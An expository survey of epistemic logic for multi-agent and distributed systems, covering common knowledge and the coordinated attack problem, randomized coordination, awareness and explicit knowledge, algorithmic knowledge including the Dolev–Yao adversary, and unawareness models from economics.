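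Perfect recall gives an upper bound on what an agent can know, so a machine that stores less may know less. A proof that an agent with perfect recall knows "early" at time 3 does not show that a program storing only the time and the latest observation knows it too. Fagin and colleagues suggest first recording every event in the local state and analysing the system under perfect recall, then working out how much the agents can forget without invalidating the analysis. In the bit-transmission problem, S can discard its message log, keep only its bit and whether an ack has arrived, and still know at exactly the same points as before that R has the bit.

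## Knowledge in groups and coordinated action

In the bit-transmission problem, S needs to know only that R has the bit before it stops sending. When several agents act together, each may also have to know what the others know. Halpern and Moses defined operators for group knowledge and used them to work out which kinds of coordination agents can achieve by exchanging messages.

### Distributed and common knowledge

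For a group G of agents, the operators are:

- **Everyone knows:** E_G φ is true if K_i φ is true for every agent i in G. E_G^k φ is φ with k copies of E_G in front.
- **Distributed knowledge:** D_G φ is true at (r, m) if φ is true at every point where all members of G have the same local states as at (r, m).
- **Common knowledge:** C_G φ is true if E_G^k φ is true for every k ≥ 1.

A group's distributed knowledge is what an agent would know if it had the local states of all the group's members. Balbiani and colleagues give the example of Anne, who knows p, and Bill, who knows p ⇒ q. Neither knows q, but they have distributed knowledge of it, and both will know it once they pool their information. Pooling does not always turn distributed knowledge into individual knowledge. At time 2 in the bit-transmission table, S and R have distributed knowledge that R has the bit and S does not know this.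 S can never know that statement, because once S learns that R has the bit, it is no longer true that S does not know this.

E_G^k φ is true if φ is true at every point reachable in k steps, where each step leads to a point that some member of G cannot distinguish from the one before. C_G φ is true if φ is true at every point reachable in any number of steps. At time 4 in the table, S is in (0, ack) and R is in 0. R cannot rule out that S is still in 0. If S is in 0, it cannot rule out that R is in λ, and if R is in λ, it cannot rule out that the bit is 1. These three steps lead to a point where the bit is 1, so E³(bit = 0) is false at time 4, although E²(bit = 0) is true.

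The muddy children puzzle shows that a higher level can matter in practice. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice does not know that Bob knows it, since her own forehead might be clean. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy and then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that Bob would have said yes if he had seen a clean forehead, so she says yes the second time, and so does Bob. Both children already knew what their father announced, but the announcement made it common knowledge. If he had told each child privately, without the other noticing, neither could have worked out the answer.

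Neither child checks infinitely many formulas. After the announcement they are in a situation in which both know that somebody is muddy and both know that they are in this situation. Halpern and Moses capture this with the equation

X ⇔ E_G(φ ∧ X).

The equation has several solutions, including the formula "false". C_G φ is the greatest fixed point, the solution that all other solutions imply. The induction rule follows from this and gives a practical way to prove common knowledge. If φ ⇒ E_G(φ ∧ ψ) is true at every point of a system, then so is φ ⇒ C_G ψ.

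### Knowing the preconditions of an action

If φ is a necessary condition for an agent's action, then the agent must know φ when it acts. Moses (2016) calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. For example, S in section one may stop sending only when it knows that R has the bit.

In the runs model, φ is a necessary condition for agent i's action α if φ is true at every point where i performs α. Moses calls α a conscious action if i's local state determines whether i performs it. Every action of i is conscious if i follows a deterministic protocol and moves at every step. The argument about S then applies to conscious actions. If i performs α at (r, m), it also performs α wherever it has the same local state, so φ is true at all those points and K_i φ is true at (r, m).

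Moses applies the principle to four agents in a row, each of which holds a natural number. Agent 1 has to print the largest of the numbers and nothing else. It holds 75, and agent 2 reports holding 100, which is in fact the largest. Agent 1 still must not print 100 if it could have received the same report in a run where agent 3 holds 150. What it needs in order to know the maximum depends on the system:

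- If each agent, starting from agent 4, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, a single message from agent 2 is enough.
- If no number can exceed 100, agent 1 can print 100 as soon as it sees it.
- If there may be a fifth agent, even all four numbers are not enough.
- Suppose that messages take one time step, agents forward only numbers larger than any they have already sent, and agent 1 has a clock and knows that nobody is more than three links away. It receives 100 at time 1 and nothing afterwards. At time 3 it knows that 100 is the maximum, because a larger number would have arrived by then.

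A designer therefore has to get the information to agent 1 and also give it a test that detects when the information is sufficient.

### Ordered actions and message chains

Suppose that none of the agents 1, 2, …, k may act before its predecessor, and that agents remember having acted. Let ψ be a stable necessary condition for agent 1's action. By the principle, agent 1 knows ψ when it acts, and it still knows ψ afterwards. Agent 2 must know that agent 1 has acted, and hence that agent 1 knows ψ. Moses repeats this argument to show that agent j can act only if K_j K_{j−1} … K_1 ψ is true.

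In an asynchronous system, where nothing limits how slow an agent or a message can be, only messages can produce such nested knowledge. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* traces this result to Leslie Lamport's 1978 "happened-before" relation. An event happened before another if it came earlier at the same agent, if it was the sending of a message and the other its receipt, or if a series of such steps connects the two. In 1986 Chandy and Misra used the relation to describe how knowledge spreads. If ψ is false at time m and K_j K_{j−1} … K_1 ψ is true at a later time, then a chain of messages has passed through agents 1, 2, …, j in that order since m, possibly with other agents in between.

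To see why, suppose there are two agents and no chain has led from agent 1 to agent 2 since time m. Agent 2 then cannot rule out a run in which agent 1 has been so slow that it has done nothing since m. In that run, agent 1 is still in the local state it had when ψ was false, so it does not know ψ. Therefore, agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows ψ.

The order of the chain matters. If agent 1 writes directly to agents 2 and 3, agent 3 knows that agent 1 knows ψ, but it can learn that agent 2 knows ψ only through a chain that includes agent 2. Clocks and delay bounds weaken this requirement. If messages from agent 1 to agent 2 take at most five time steps, and agent 1 tells agent 3 that it wrote to agent 2 at time 0, then at time 5 agent 3 knows, without hearing from agent 2, that agent 2 has the message.

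Moses's theorems do not apply directly to asynchronous systems, because an agent's local state in these systems does not determine whether the agent gets to move now. He states that variants do apply, including to nondeterministic protocols.

### Coordinated attack

If two agents must act at the same moment or not at all, any necessary condition for their actions must be common knowledge when they act. Let ψ be a necessary condition for A's action. Whenever B acts, A acts too, so ψ is also a necessary condition for B's action. By the principle that an agent must know the necessary conditions for its action when it acts, each agent must know ψ when it acts. They always act together, so E ψ, which means that both know ψ, is itself a necessary condition for both actions. Repeating the argument with E ψ gives E² ψ, then E³ ψ, and so on, so no finite nesting of knowledge is enough and ψ must be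 common knowledge. Protocols for simultaneous Byzantine agreement, in which agents must settle on a value at the same time although some may be faulty, face a version of this requirement.

The best-known task of this kind is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, and either will lose if he attacks alone. They will not attack unless they agree to, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. If general A sends "attack at dawn" and the two then exchange acknowledgements, each delivery adds only one level of knowledge, as in the bit-transmission problem.

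Halpern and Moses prove that no other scheme does better. Their proof assumes that if agent i receives nothing after time m′ and before time m, then there is a run that is the same up to m′, in which i has the same history until m, and in which no other agent receives a message from m′ until m. An agent that receives nothing therefore cannot rule out that the network is losing everyone else's messages.

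The proof also uses the fixed-point equation. If C_G φ is true, every member of G knows that it is. So if any one member has the same history at two points, C_G φ is either true at both or false at both.

Let r be a run and m a time, and let r⁰ be a silent run with the same initial states and clock readings as r, in which no message arrives before m. Then C_G φ has the same truth value at (r, m) and (r⁰, m). The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered in r before m.

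- **No deliveries.** Every agent has the same history in r and r⁰, so the claim follows at once.
- **From at most d deliveries to d + 1.** Let the last delivery be to agent j at time m′, and let i be another member of G. Since i receives nothing after m′, the assumption gives a run r′ in which i has the same history at m but j does not receive that last message. C_G φ therefore has the same truth value at (r, m) and (r′, m). At most d messages arrive in r′, so by the induction hypothesis C_G φ has the same truth value at (r′, m) and (r⁰, m).

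If no message arrives, the generals do not attack, so "both are attacking" is not common knowledge in that run. The theorem then implies that it never becomes common knowledge in any run. The generals can attack only when it is common knowledge that both are attacking, so they never attack under a correct protocol, even if every message is delivered.

Facts can still become common knowledge in other ways. For example, if all agents can see the same clock, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not any messages arrive. Reliable delivery alone does not help, however, because the same proof works for a network that delivers every message eventually but with no limit on the delay.

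### Uncertain timing and weaker variants

Even a bound on message delay may not be enough for common knowledge. Suppose that every message arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and that the sender does not write the time on it. The sender knows that the receiver has the message only after ε seconds. The receiver may have received it immediately, so it has to wait another ε seconds to be sure that the sender knows this. Since the sender does not know when the receiver started waiting, "the sender knows that the receiver knows", repeated k times, becomes true only kε seconds after sending. Common knowledge requires this to be true for every k, so the message never becomes common knowledge. It would become common knowledge after ε seconds if the delay were always exactly ε, or if both agents had the same clock and the sender had written the time on the message. The obstacle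 is uncertainty about timing, however slight, and Halpern and Moses argue that practically every real system has some.

They therefore define weaker variants by replacing E_G in the fixed-point equation.

| Variant | When each agent knows the fact | Coordination it supports | Conditions under which messages can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | at the same moment | simultaneous action | exact delays, or a delay bound and a shared clock |
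| ε-common knowledge | within an interval of length ε | actions at most ε apart | a broadcast that reaches everyone within ε |
| Timestamped common knowledge | when its own clock shows T | action at local time T | a delay bound and a bound on the difference between clocks |
| Eventual common knowledge | at some time in the run | everyone acts eventually | reliable delivery with any delay |

Timestamped common knowledge suits protocols that work in phases, because "the end of phase 3" can serve as the time T even if the agents do not reach it at the same moment. If all clocks always agree, timestamped common knowledge is the same as common knowledge at time T.

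Eventual common knowledge does not solve the generals' problem. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may get lost, no protocol that ever leads to an attack can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other will attack sooner or later. The fixed-point definition matters here because it is not equivalent to an infinite conjunction of "everyone eventually knows". Suppose that every messenger arrives and the generals acknowledge each other's messages forever. For every k, they eventually reach k levels of knowledge that A favours an attack, so the infinite conjunction is true from the start. But they never have all the levels at once, and eventual common knowledge in the fixed-point sense never arises.

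Designing a system as if common knowledge were available can still be safe. Halpern and Moses's condition is that every history an agent can have in the real system also occurs in an idealised system where the agents do have common knowledge. No agent then observes anything that contradicts the idealisation. The agents may still act at slightly different times, as when two database sites commit the same transaction.

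### Attacking with high probability

The generals can also accept a small risk of disagreement. In the randomised version of the problem, processes exchange messages for R rounds and then each decides 0 or 1. If any process starts with input 0, all must decide 0. If all inputs are 1 and every message arrives, all must decide 1. An adversary chooses the inputs and the lost messages without seeing the processes' coin flips.

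George Varghese and Nancy Lynch solved this problem in 1996 by giving each process an "information level". The level starts at 0, and a process moves to level l + 1 once it hears that all the others have reached at least level l. One process secretly draws a key k between 1 and R and attaches it to its messages. At the end, a process decides 1 if it knows the key, knows that all inputs are 1 and has reached level k. The final levels of any two processes differ by at most one, so for any choice by the adversary, at most one of the R keys leads to disagreement. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most 1/R.

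In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) prove that these levels measure nested knowledge. If φ describes the inputs, process p is at level n ≥ 1 exactly when K_p E^{n−1} φ is true and K_p E^n φ is false. At level 1 a process knows all the inputs, and at level 2 it knows that everyone knows them. The processes still cannot attain common knowledge, but the algorithm requires only a finite level, and the adversary cannot tell which level that is.

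They also raise the lower bound on the risk from 1/(R + 1) to 1/R, which shows that the algorithm is optimal. Let d be the largest probability of disagreement the adversary can cause. A process is equally likely to decide 1 in any two situations it cannot distinguish, and in any one situation the probabilities for two processes differ by at most d. Suppose that all inputs are 1. A process at level 0 has not heard from some other process, whose input might be 0, so it must decide 0. A process at level l cannot rule out that another process is only at level l − 1, so its probability of deciding 1 is at most d higher than that process's would be. The probability at level l is therefore at most l·d. If every message arrives, all processes reach level R and must decide 1, so R·d ≥ 1, which means d ≥ 1/R.

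With ten rounds the risk is thus at least 10%, and halving the risk takes twice as many rounds. If the adversary has to let at least one message through in every round, the risk might fall exponentially, since Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove only a lower bound of c·3^{−R} for some constant c. They note that the Varghese–Lynch algorithm may no longer be optimal in this model.

### Whether the agents know the protocol

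These results depend on the assumption that the agents know the protocol. The system contains only runs in which everyone follows it, and any fact that is true at every point of a system is common knowledge. If the modeller of the bit-transmission problem adds runs in which a faulty R sends acks from the start, S can receive an ack while R is still in state λ, so K_S K_R(bit) is no longer true when an ack arrives.

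*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) makes the assumption adjustable, using models that specify who knows whose strategy, who knows that they know it, and so on. It illustrates the difference with the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Player a sees that b holds a playable 1 and that c holds a 2, which c could play next. Player a's strategy is to tell c about the 2 if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that she has no 1. If b knows this strategy, b can infer from the hint to c that she has a 1. But a can rely on b to make that inference only if a knows that b knows the strategy.

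Agreement can require all levels of such knowledge. In another example from Sierra Miranda and Studer, agents a and b have inputs 0 and 1, and both inputs are common knowledge. Agent a picks the smaller input as the output but does not announce her choice. They prove that the choice of 0 is common knowledge if and only if a's strategy is. They conclude that consensus requires common knowledge of strategies, but the result depends on a not announcing her choice. If both agents could see which value a had picked, the choice would be common knowledge whatever they knew about her strategy.

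Without the assumption, negative introspection can also fail in their models, because an agent who does not know another's strategy may consider it possible that she herself knows it. Negative introspection holds again when all strategies are common knowledge. The runs model can represent uncertainty about a protocol without losing S5, by including the runs of every protocol that the agents consider possible. It is then common knowledge only that the agents follow one of these protocols.

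The usual assumption is reasonable when a designer installs the same protocol in every agent before the system starts. Changing the protocol of a running network is harder. Halpern and Moses mention that people who introduce a new communication convention would want to make it common knowledge. By Halpern and Moses's theorem, these people cannot do so by sending messages over a network that may lose them.

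## Awareness and explicit knowledge

By the definition of K_i, a process that stores a 600-digit number knows the number's prime factors, even if it has no way to find them. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Fagin and Halpern kept this notion of knowledge and added a stronger one that also requires the agent to be aware of the fact. They built on Hector Levesque's 1984 distinction between implicit and explicit belief.

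### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Their logic of general awareness starts from a Kripke structure and gives each agent i a set of formulas 𝒜_i(s) at every state s. Two new operators use this set:

- A_i φ ("i is aware of φ") is true at s if φ belongs to 𝒜_i(s).
- X_i φ ("i explicitly knows φ") is true at s if K_i φ and A_i φ are both true there.

K_i φ keeps its meaning but is now called implicit knowledge. An agent can be aware of a formula without knowing whether it is true. The logic puts no restrictions on the awareness sets, so a set may contain φ without ¬φ, or φ ∨ ψ without ψ ∨ φ.

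Suppose a monitoring program has stored the report "the main server is down" (p) and the rule "if the main server is down, the backup is running" (p ⇒ q). Both are true at every point the program cannot rule out, and so is q. The program's awareness set contains only p and p ⇒ q.

| Formula | Implicitly known | In the awareness set | Explicitly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes |
| p ⇒ q | yes | yes | yes |
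| q | yes | no | no |

Explicit knowledge is therefore not closed under implication. Nor does it have to include every tautology, since the program is not aware of p ∨ ¬p. But both forms of omniscience return as soon as the agent is aware of the formula in question. Fagin and colleagues show that an agent explicitly knows every valid formula of which it is aware, and that the following law holds:

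(X_i φ ∧ X_i(φ ⇒ ψ) ∧ A_i ψ) ⇒ X_i ψ.

If an operator asks the program about q and the question adds q to its awareness set, the program explicitly knows q at once, whether or not it has inferred q.

The example works only because the awareness set contains p ⇒ q but not q. If awareness sets are closed under subformulas, an agent that explicitly knows p ⇒ q is also aware of q, so explicit knowledge is again closed under implication. Whether a modeller should accept that condition depends on what awareness means.

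### Three readings of awareness

Being aware of something can mean having the concept of it. Someone who has never heard of a SIMM, a type of computer memory module, cannot know or even wonder whether SIMMs are getting cheaper. The natural condition for this reading is that primitive propositions generate awareness. The modeller chooses a set of primitive propositions, and the agent is aware of exactly those formulas that mention only propositions from that set. Reordering a disjunction therefore doesn't affect whether the agent is aware of it. An agent that is aware of φ is also aware of A_i φ, because both formulas mention the same propositions.

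Under this condition, an agent explicitly knows everything that it implicitly knows and can express in its vocabulary. A process with the vocabulary to state the factors of its 600-digit number therefore knows them explicitly. Lacking a concept differs from lacking computing power, and economists usually model the lack of a concept with state spaces of different richness instead of sets of formulas. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) develops a logic for an intermediate case, in which agents are aware of a concept but not of the properties that define it.

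**Attending to the fact.** *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) describes a woman who knows the colour of her smartphone but is not thinking about it while she reads a cookbook. If someone asks her, the knowledge becomes available. Kubono and Tojo generate awareness from primitive propositions here too, which is a simplification because anyone thinking about p and q then counts as aware of every compound of the two, however long. A person attending to a recipe also counts as aware that she is attending to it. On this reading, awareness sets should be able to shrink even if the agent has perfect recall, since people stop thinking about things they have not forgotten.

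Being aware of φ can mean being able to work out whether φ is true within some time limit T. Closure under subformulas is unreasonable on this reading, because a program can recognise φ ∨ ¬φ as a tautology without working out whether φ is true. Fagin and colleagues suggest a milder condition, that an agent aware of φ ∧ ψ is aware of both φ and ψ. Order can also matter, since a program that evaluates disjunctions from the left may confirm φ ∨ ψ quickly because φ is easy, but run out of time on ψ ∨ φ because ψ is hard. The monitoring program fits this reading because it can represent the claim that the backup is running but has not worked out that the claim is true.

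### Awareness in an interpreted system

To add awareness to an interpreted system, the modeller makes the set a function of the local state, so that A_i φ is true at (r, m) if φ belongs to 𝒜_i(r_i(m)). An agent then has the same awareness set at all points it cannot distinguish, which gives two laws:

- A_i φ ⇒ K_i A_i φ,
- ¬A_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬A_i φ.

An agent thus implicitly knows what it is and is not aware of. This is reasonable on all three readings, provided the local state records whatever awareness depends on. For example, if awareness means attention, the local state has to include what the agent is attending to.

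Introspection now requires awareness too. X_i φ does not imply X_i X_i φ, because agent i may be unaware of the formula X_i φ. But suppose i explicitly knows φ and is aware of X_i φ. Then K_i φ implies K_i K_i φ, and A_i φ implies K_i A_i φ, provided that i's awareness does not differ between points it cannot distinguish. So i implicitly knows X_i φ and, because it is aware of that formula, explicitly knows it.

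It is harder for an agent to know explicitly that it is unaware of something. If primitive propositions generate awareness, an agent that is aware of ¬A_i φ must also be aware of φ, so X_i ¬A_i φ is never true. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo note that, without naming a particular fact, the standard logics cannot express that an agent knows there are facts it is unaware of. They add quantification to the language to make this possible.

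In the bit-transmission problem, suppose S's awareness set contains only bit = 0, bit = 1 and recack. When an ack arrives, S explicitly knows recack, but it knows only implicitly that R has the bit's value. S can still stop sending at the right moment, because it only has to test for recack. If the awareness set instead contained every formula built from these three propositions, S would also be aware of K_R(bit = 0), even though it has no representation of R. Defining awareness by a set of propositions therefore limits which facts an agent can consider, but not which agents it can consider.

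### Knowledge computed by an algorithm

Where awareness means the ability to compute an answer, a modeller can specify the computation itself. Fagin and colleagues split agent i's local state into a pair ⟨alg, ℓ⟩, in which alg is an algorithm and ℓ is the rest of the agent's data. The agent runs alg on a formula φ and the data ℓ, and the algorithm always stops with one of three answers:

- "Yes" means that the agent knows φ.
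- "No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is not the same as φ being false.
- "?" means that the algorithm cannot tell.

In this framework, called algorithmic knowledge, X_i φ is true exactly when the answer is "Yes".

The local state includes the algorithm because the existence of a correct algorithm is not enough. At any point, either a program that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" is right about whether the agent knows φ. The agent could run both, but it would not know which answer was correct.

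An algorithm is sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct, and complete if it never answers "?". An unsound algorithm can answer "Yes" when φ is false, in which case X_i describes belief. Soundness alone guarantees little, since an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound.

Algorithmic knowledge provides awareness sets without a separate assumption. Let i be aware of φ if i's algorithm answers "Yes" or "No" for φ. If the algorithm is sound, X_i φ is equivalent to K_i φ ∧ A_i φ. A "Yes" implies both conjuncts. Conversely, if K_i φ is true and the algorithm gives a definite answer, soundness rules out "No", so the answer is "Yes".

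Encryption shows why the difference between information and computation matters. Suppose agents i and j both receive a message encrypted with a public function, but only i has the secret key. The encrypted text determines the content, so both implicitly know it. Agent i can decrypt the message and learn the content explicitly, while j would need an infeasible amount of computation. If j later obtains the key, the modeller can treat the key as new data that j's existing algorithm can use, or as a new algorithm.

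Limited computing power does not always leave gaps in knowledge. If Alice's information leaves only three possible situations, she may be able to check a formula in all three. She would then explicitly know every tautology she checks, but she could not tell which of the formulas she knows are tautologies, because that depends on all situations, not just her three.

### Knowledge derived by rules

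Because the agent can use any algorithm, algorithmic knowledge obeys hardly any general laws. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella obtains more laws by requiring the agent to reason with a fixed set of deduction rules. Each state contains a finite set of observations. The agent implicitly knows what is true at all states with the same observations, and explicitly knows what it can derive from those observations using the rules.

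Pucella's main example is the Dolev–Yao adversary, a standard model of an attacker who intercepts messages and can decrypt them only with the right keys. Let encr(m, k) be message m encrypted with key k, inv(k) the key that undoes k, and conc(m_1, m_2) two messages joined together. The symbol ▷ separates the premises of a rule from its conclusion:

- recv(m) ▷ has(m)
- has(inv(k)), has(encr(m, k)) ▷ has(m)
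- has(conc(m_1, m_2)) ▷ has(m_1)
- has(conc(m_1, m_2)) ▷ has(m_2)

Suppose the adversary has intercepted encr(m, k_1), encr(inv(k_1), k_2) and inv(k_2). It can recover m as follows:

1. has(inv(k_2)) and has(encr(inv(k_1), k_2)) follow from the interceptions by the rule for recv.
2. has(inv(k_1)) follows from these two facts by the decryption rule.
3. has(encr(m, k_1)) follows from the remaining interception.
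4. has(m) follows from steps 2 and 3 by the decryption rule.

Without inv(k_2), the derivation cannot get past the first step, so the adversary does not explicitly know has(m). It still knows has(m) implicitly, because Pucella counts has(m) as true whenever m is part of an intercepted message.

Implicit and explicit knowledge are both useful in a specification. With several agents, the formula K_A ¬X_E has(m) means that agent A implicitly knows that the adversary E cannot extract m. The model checker MCMAS-X can check properties that involve explicit knowledge.

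Each deduction rule t_1, …, t_n ▷ t translates into an axiom,

(X t_1 ∧ … ∧ X t_n) ⇒ X t.

These axioms can be used to prove that an agent can derive a formula, but not that it cannot derive it. Pucella therefore proves completeness for agents that have at least the given rules. New observations never remove explicit knowledge, because every earlier derivation still works. If the modeller leaves the rules open, deciding whether a single-agent formula can be true in some model is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. If the rules are fixed, the difficulty also depends on how hard it is to find derivations. With the adversary's rules, a program can find them in polynomial time.

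### Where awareness sets come from

The logic of general awareness does not explain why an awareness set contains some formulas and not others. The modeller represents the monitoring program's failure to infer q by leaving q out of the set, and would have included q if the program had inferred it.

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) prove that the framework rules out very little. For any finite set F of formulas, even one that contains both p and ¬p, there is a model in which the agent explicitly knows exactly the formulas in F. The model has one state, and the agent considers no state possible. Every formula is therefore vacuously true at all the states it considers possible, so it implicitly knows every formula. Its awareness set is F, so it explicitly knows only the formulas in F. Interpreted systems exclude this model, because an agent always considers the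 actual point possible. Even then, Halpern and Pucella prove that for a single agent, X φ ⇒ φ is the only law of explicit knowledge beyond those of propositional logic.

Fagin and colleagues regard the flexibility as a strength. Because the logic separates implicit knowledge from awareness, a modeller can choose an interpretation of awareness, impose conditions to match, and see which forms of omniscience remain. Halpern and Pucella also give a case where stipulating awareness is appropriate. Alice wants to estimate whether Eve has decrypted a message, but does not know which algorithm Eve is using. Alice can assign probabilities to situations in which Eve is or is not aware of the content, without having to guess at a particular algorithm.

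Awareness sets are less suitable for describing an agent's own uncertainty. Suppose n is a large prime and Alice does not know whether it is prime. Since n is prime in every possible state, the model can represent her ignorance only by leaving "n is prime" out of her awareness set. But Alice is thinking about that question and considers both answers possible. Halpern and Pucella find it more natural to include impossible worlds, here one in which n is composite, which Alice has not ruled out.

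Lorini and Song, in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, derive awareness from a belief base, a set of formulas that the agent has stored. The agent explicitly believes the formulas in the base, implicitly believes whatever is true in all the situations that satisfy the base, and is aware of every formula whose primitive propositions all occur in the base. Suppose the base contains

p_1, p_2, p_1 ⇒ p_3 and (p_2 ∧ p_3) ⇒ p_4.

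The agent implicitly believes p_4, which follows in two steps, and it is aware of p_4, which occurs in the last formula. But it does not explicitly believe p_4 until it has drawn the inference and stored the result. Implicit belief and awareness are therefore necessary but not sufficient for explicit belief. This avoids the odd result that the monitoring program explicitly knew q as soon as somebody asked about it. The drawback is that an agent cannot think about a proposition unless one of its beliefs already mentions it.

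The theorem about arbitrary sets F also applies to algorithmic knowledge, since an algorithm can look up its answers in a list. A belief base can likewise contain any formulas. But these accounts make the assumption easier to test, because an engineer can read a deployed program's code or inspect its database to check whether it would return q. A modeller who has such evidence should use it, and stipulate awareness only for agents whose workings are unknown or irrelevant to the question.

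### Aware of the answer but not of the reasons

Kubono and Tojo object to the definition of explicit knowledge itself. In their example, two students take a geometry exam that asks whether angle x is 30 degrees. Four propositions matter for the last step of the proof:

- p_2: two sides of a triangle are equal.
- p_3: the two angles opposite these sides add up to 60 degrees.
- f_3: angles opposite equal sides are equal.
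- p_4: x is 30 degrees.

Both students implicitly know all four, since these follow from the diagram and the theorems they have learned. Student a is aware of all of them. Student b has not thought of the theorem about exterior angles, so she never arrives at p_3 and is unaware of it. She is aware of p_4 because the exam question mentions it. She therefore explicitly knows p_4 by Fagin and Halpern's definition, although she cannot answer the question.

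Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to add a second indistinguishability relation to the one based on an agent's information. The second relation links two worlds if the agent is aware of the same propositions in both and those propositions have the same truth values in both. She explicitly knows φ if she is aware of φ and φ is true in every world she can reach by a chain of links, in which each link can come from either relation.

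Their model for the exam has three worlds. In the actual world w, all four propositions are true. In v only p_3 is false, and in u both p_3 and p_4 are false. Student b cannot tell w from v because they differ only in p_3, which she is unaware of. Neither student can tell v from u, because the proof fails without p_3. A chain therefore leads b from w through v to u, where p_4 is false, so she does not explicitly know p_4. Student a is aware of p_3 and can tell w from v, so she explicitly knows p_4.

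Under the new definition, explicit knowledge still implies implicit knowledge and awareness, but those two together imply explicit knowledge only if the agent is aware of every proposition. The result for b depends on the modeller including v, a world that b's information already rules out. Without v, no chain would lead from w to u, and b would again explicitly know p_4. The modeller therefore has to justify the choice of worlds as well as the awareness sets.

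The definition does not limit computation either. An agent who explicitly knows some premises also explicitly knows every consequence she is aware of. An agent who explicitly knew the four formulas in Lorini and Song's base would therefore explicitly know p_4 without taking the two steps. Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave aside such cases, including a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate.

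### Awareness of other agents

Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, study awareness of agents instead of formulas and define it as a form of knowledge. They distinguish de re awareness from de dicto awareness. An agent is aware of another de re if she is aware of that particular individual, whether or not she knows the property used to describe it. She is aware de dicto if she knows that somebody or something fits the description, even if she doesn't know which individual it is.

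Ann leaves a museum and sees a parked car, c, which is an unmarked police vehicle. A text message tells her that the self-driving car she booked, a WeRide, has arrived. The WeRide is car b, which is around the corner where she cannot see it. As far as Ann can tell, the car in front of her might be the WeRide. The model has two worlds that she cannot distinguish:

| World | Car c, in front of Ann | Car b, around the corner |
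|---|---|---|
| Actual | police vehicle | WeRide |
| Alternative | WeRide | absent |

Naumov and Pavlova evaluate formulas for an agent in a world, so that a formula such as "is a police vehicle" expresses a property of an agent. They define two operators for agent a in world w:

- R φ (de re) is true if some agent has property φ in w and is present in every world that a cannot distinguish from w.
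- D φ (de dicto) is true if every world that a cannot distinguish from w contains some agent with property φ.

Ann is aware of a police vehicle de re, because c is a police vehicle in the actual world and is present in both worlds. She is not aware of one de dicto, because the alternative world contains no police vehicle. She is aware of a WeRide de dicto, because each world contains one, but not de re, because the actual WeRide, b, is absent from the alternative world.

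The two operators obey different laws. An agent who is de dicto aware of φ knows that she is, so D φ ⇒ K D φ is valid. R φ ⇒ K R φ is not valid, and Ann is a counterexample, since she does not know that there is a police vehicle near her. R(φ ∨ ψ) implies R φ ∨ R ψ, because the individual must actually have one of the properties. D does not distribute over disjunction, since someone who hears a siren may know that a police car or an ambulance is near without knowing which.

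Under these definitions, awareness derives from the worlds an agent cannot distinguish, so they need no stipulated sets of formulas but inherit logical omniscience. If φ ⇒ ψ is valid, an agent who is aware of something with property φ is also aware of something with property ψ, however hard the implication is to prove. An agent can also be de re aware of another agent without having noticed it, because de re awareness requires only that the other agent be present in all the worlds under consideration. In the bit-transmission system, R is present at every point, so S would be de re aware of R from the start, although nothing in S's local state represents R.

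## Unawareness as the lack of a concept

An agent that does not know whether p is true may be uncertain or unaware. An uncertain agent can consider p but cannot tell whether it is true, while an unaware agent lacks the concept and has never considered p. Economists often illustrate unawareness with a story about Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson, which *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) traces to a 1989 paper by Geanakoplos. If a dog barks, Watson knows that it barked. If the dog stays quiet, it never occurs to him to wonder whether it barked.

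Awareness sets represent the lack of a concept by listing the formulas an agent can consider. Economists usually work with events, which are sets of states, and have tried to derive unawareness from the structure of the states.

### Defining unawareness by knowledge

Let Ω be the set of all states and ¬E the complement of an event E. K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set where it is unaware of E. This K describes knowledge the agent actually has, so it corresponds to explicit knowledge X_i, not implicit knowledge K_i.

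In 1994 Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini defined an agent as unaware of E if it does not know E and does not know that it does not know E:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).

Halpern and Rêgo explain in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* that the underlying idea is that an agent unaware of E does not know E, does not know that it does not know E, does not know that it does not know that it does not know E, and so on without end. Modica and Rustichini showed that under suitable assumptions the first two levels are enough. They also required symmetry, meaning that an agent is aware of E exactly when it is aware of ¬E, which helps to distinguish being unaware of an event from assigning it probability zero.

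In an ordinary state space, the agent considers some set of states possible at each state, and it knows E if E contains all of them. If negative introspection holds, an agent that does not know E knows that it does not, so U(E) is empty. Negative introspection must therefore fail in a model of Watson. Suppose there are two states, "bark" and "quiet". In "bark" Watson considers only "bark" possible, and in "quiet" both.

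In "quiet", Watson does not know that the dog barked. The event that he does not know this is {quiet}, and he does not know that event either, because he cannot rule out "bark". The definition therefore makes him unaware of the barking, as intended. But the event that the dog did not bark is also {quiet}. Watson knows it in neither state, so the event that he does not know it is Ω, which he always knows. The definition thus makes him aware of the dog's not barking but unaware of its barking, which violates symmetry.

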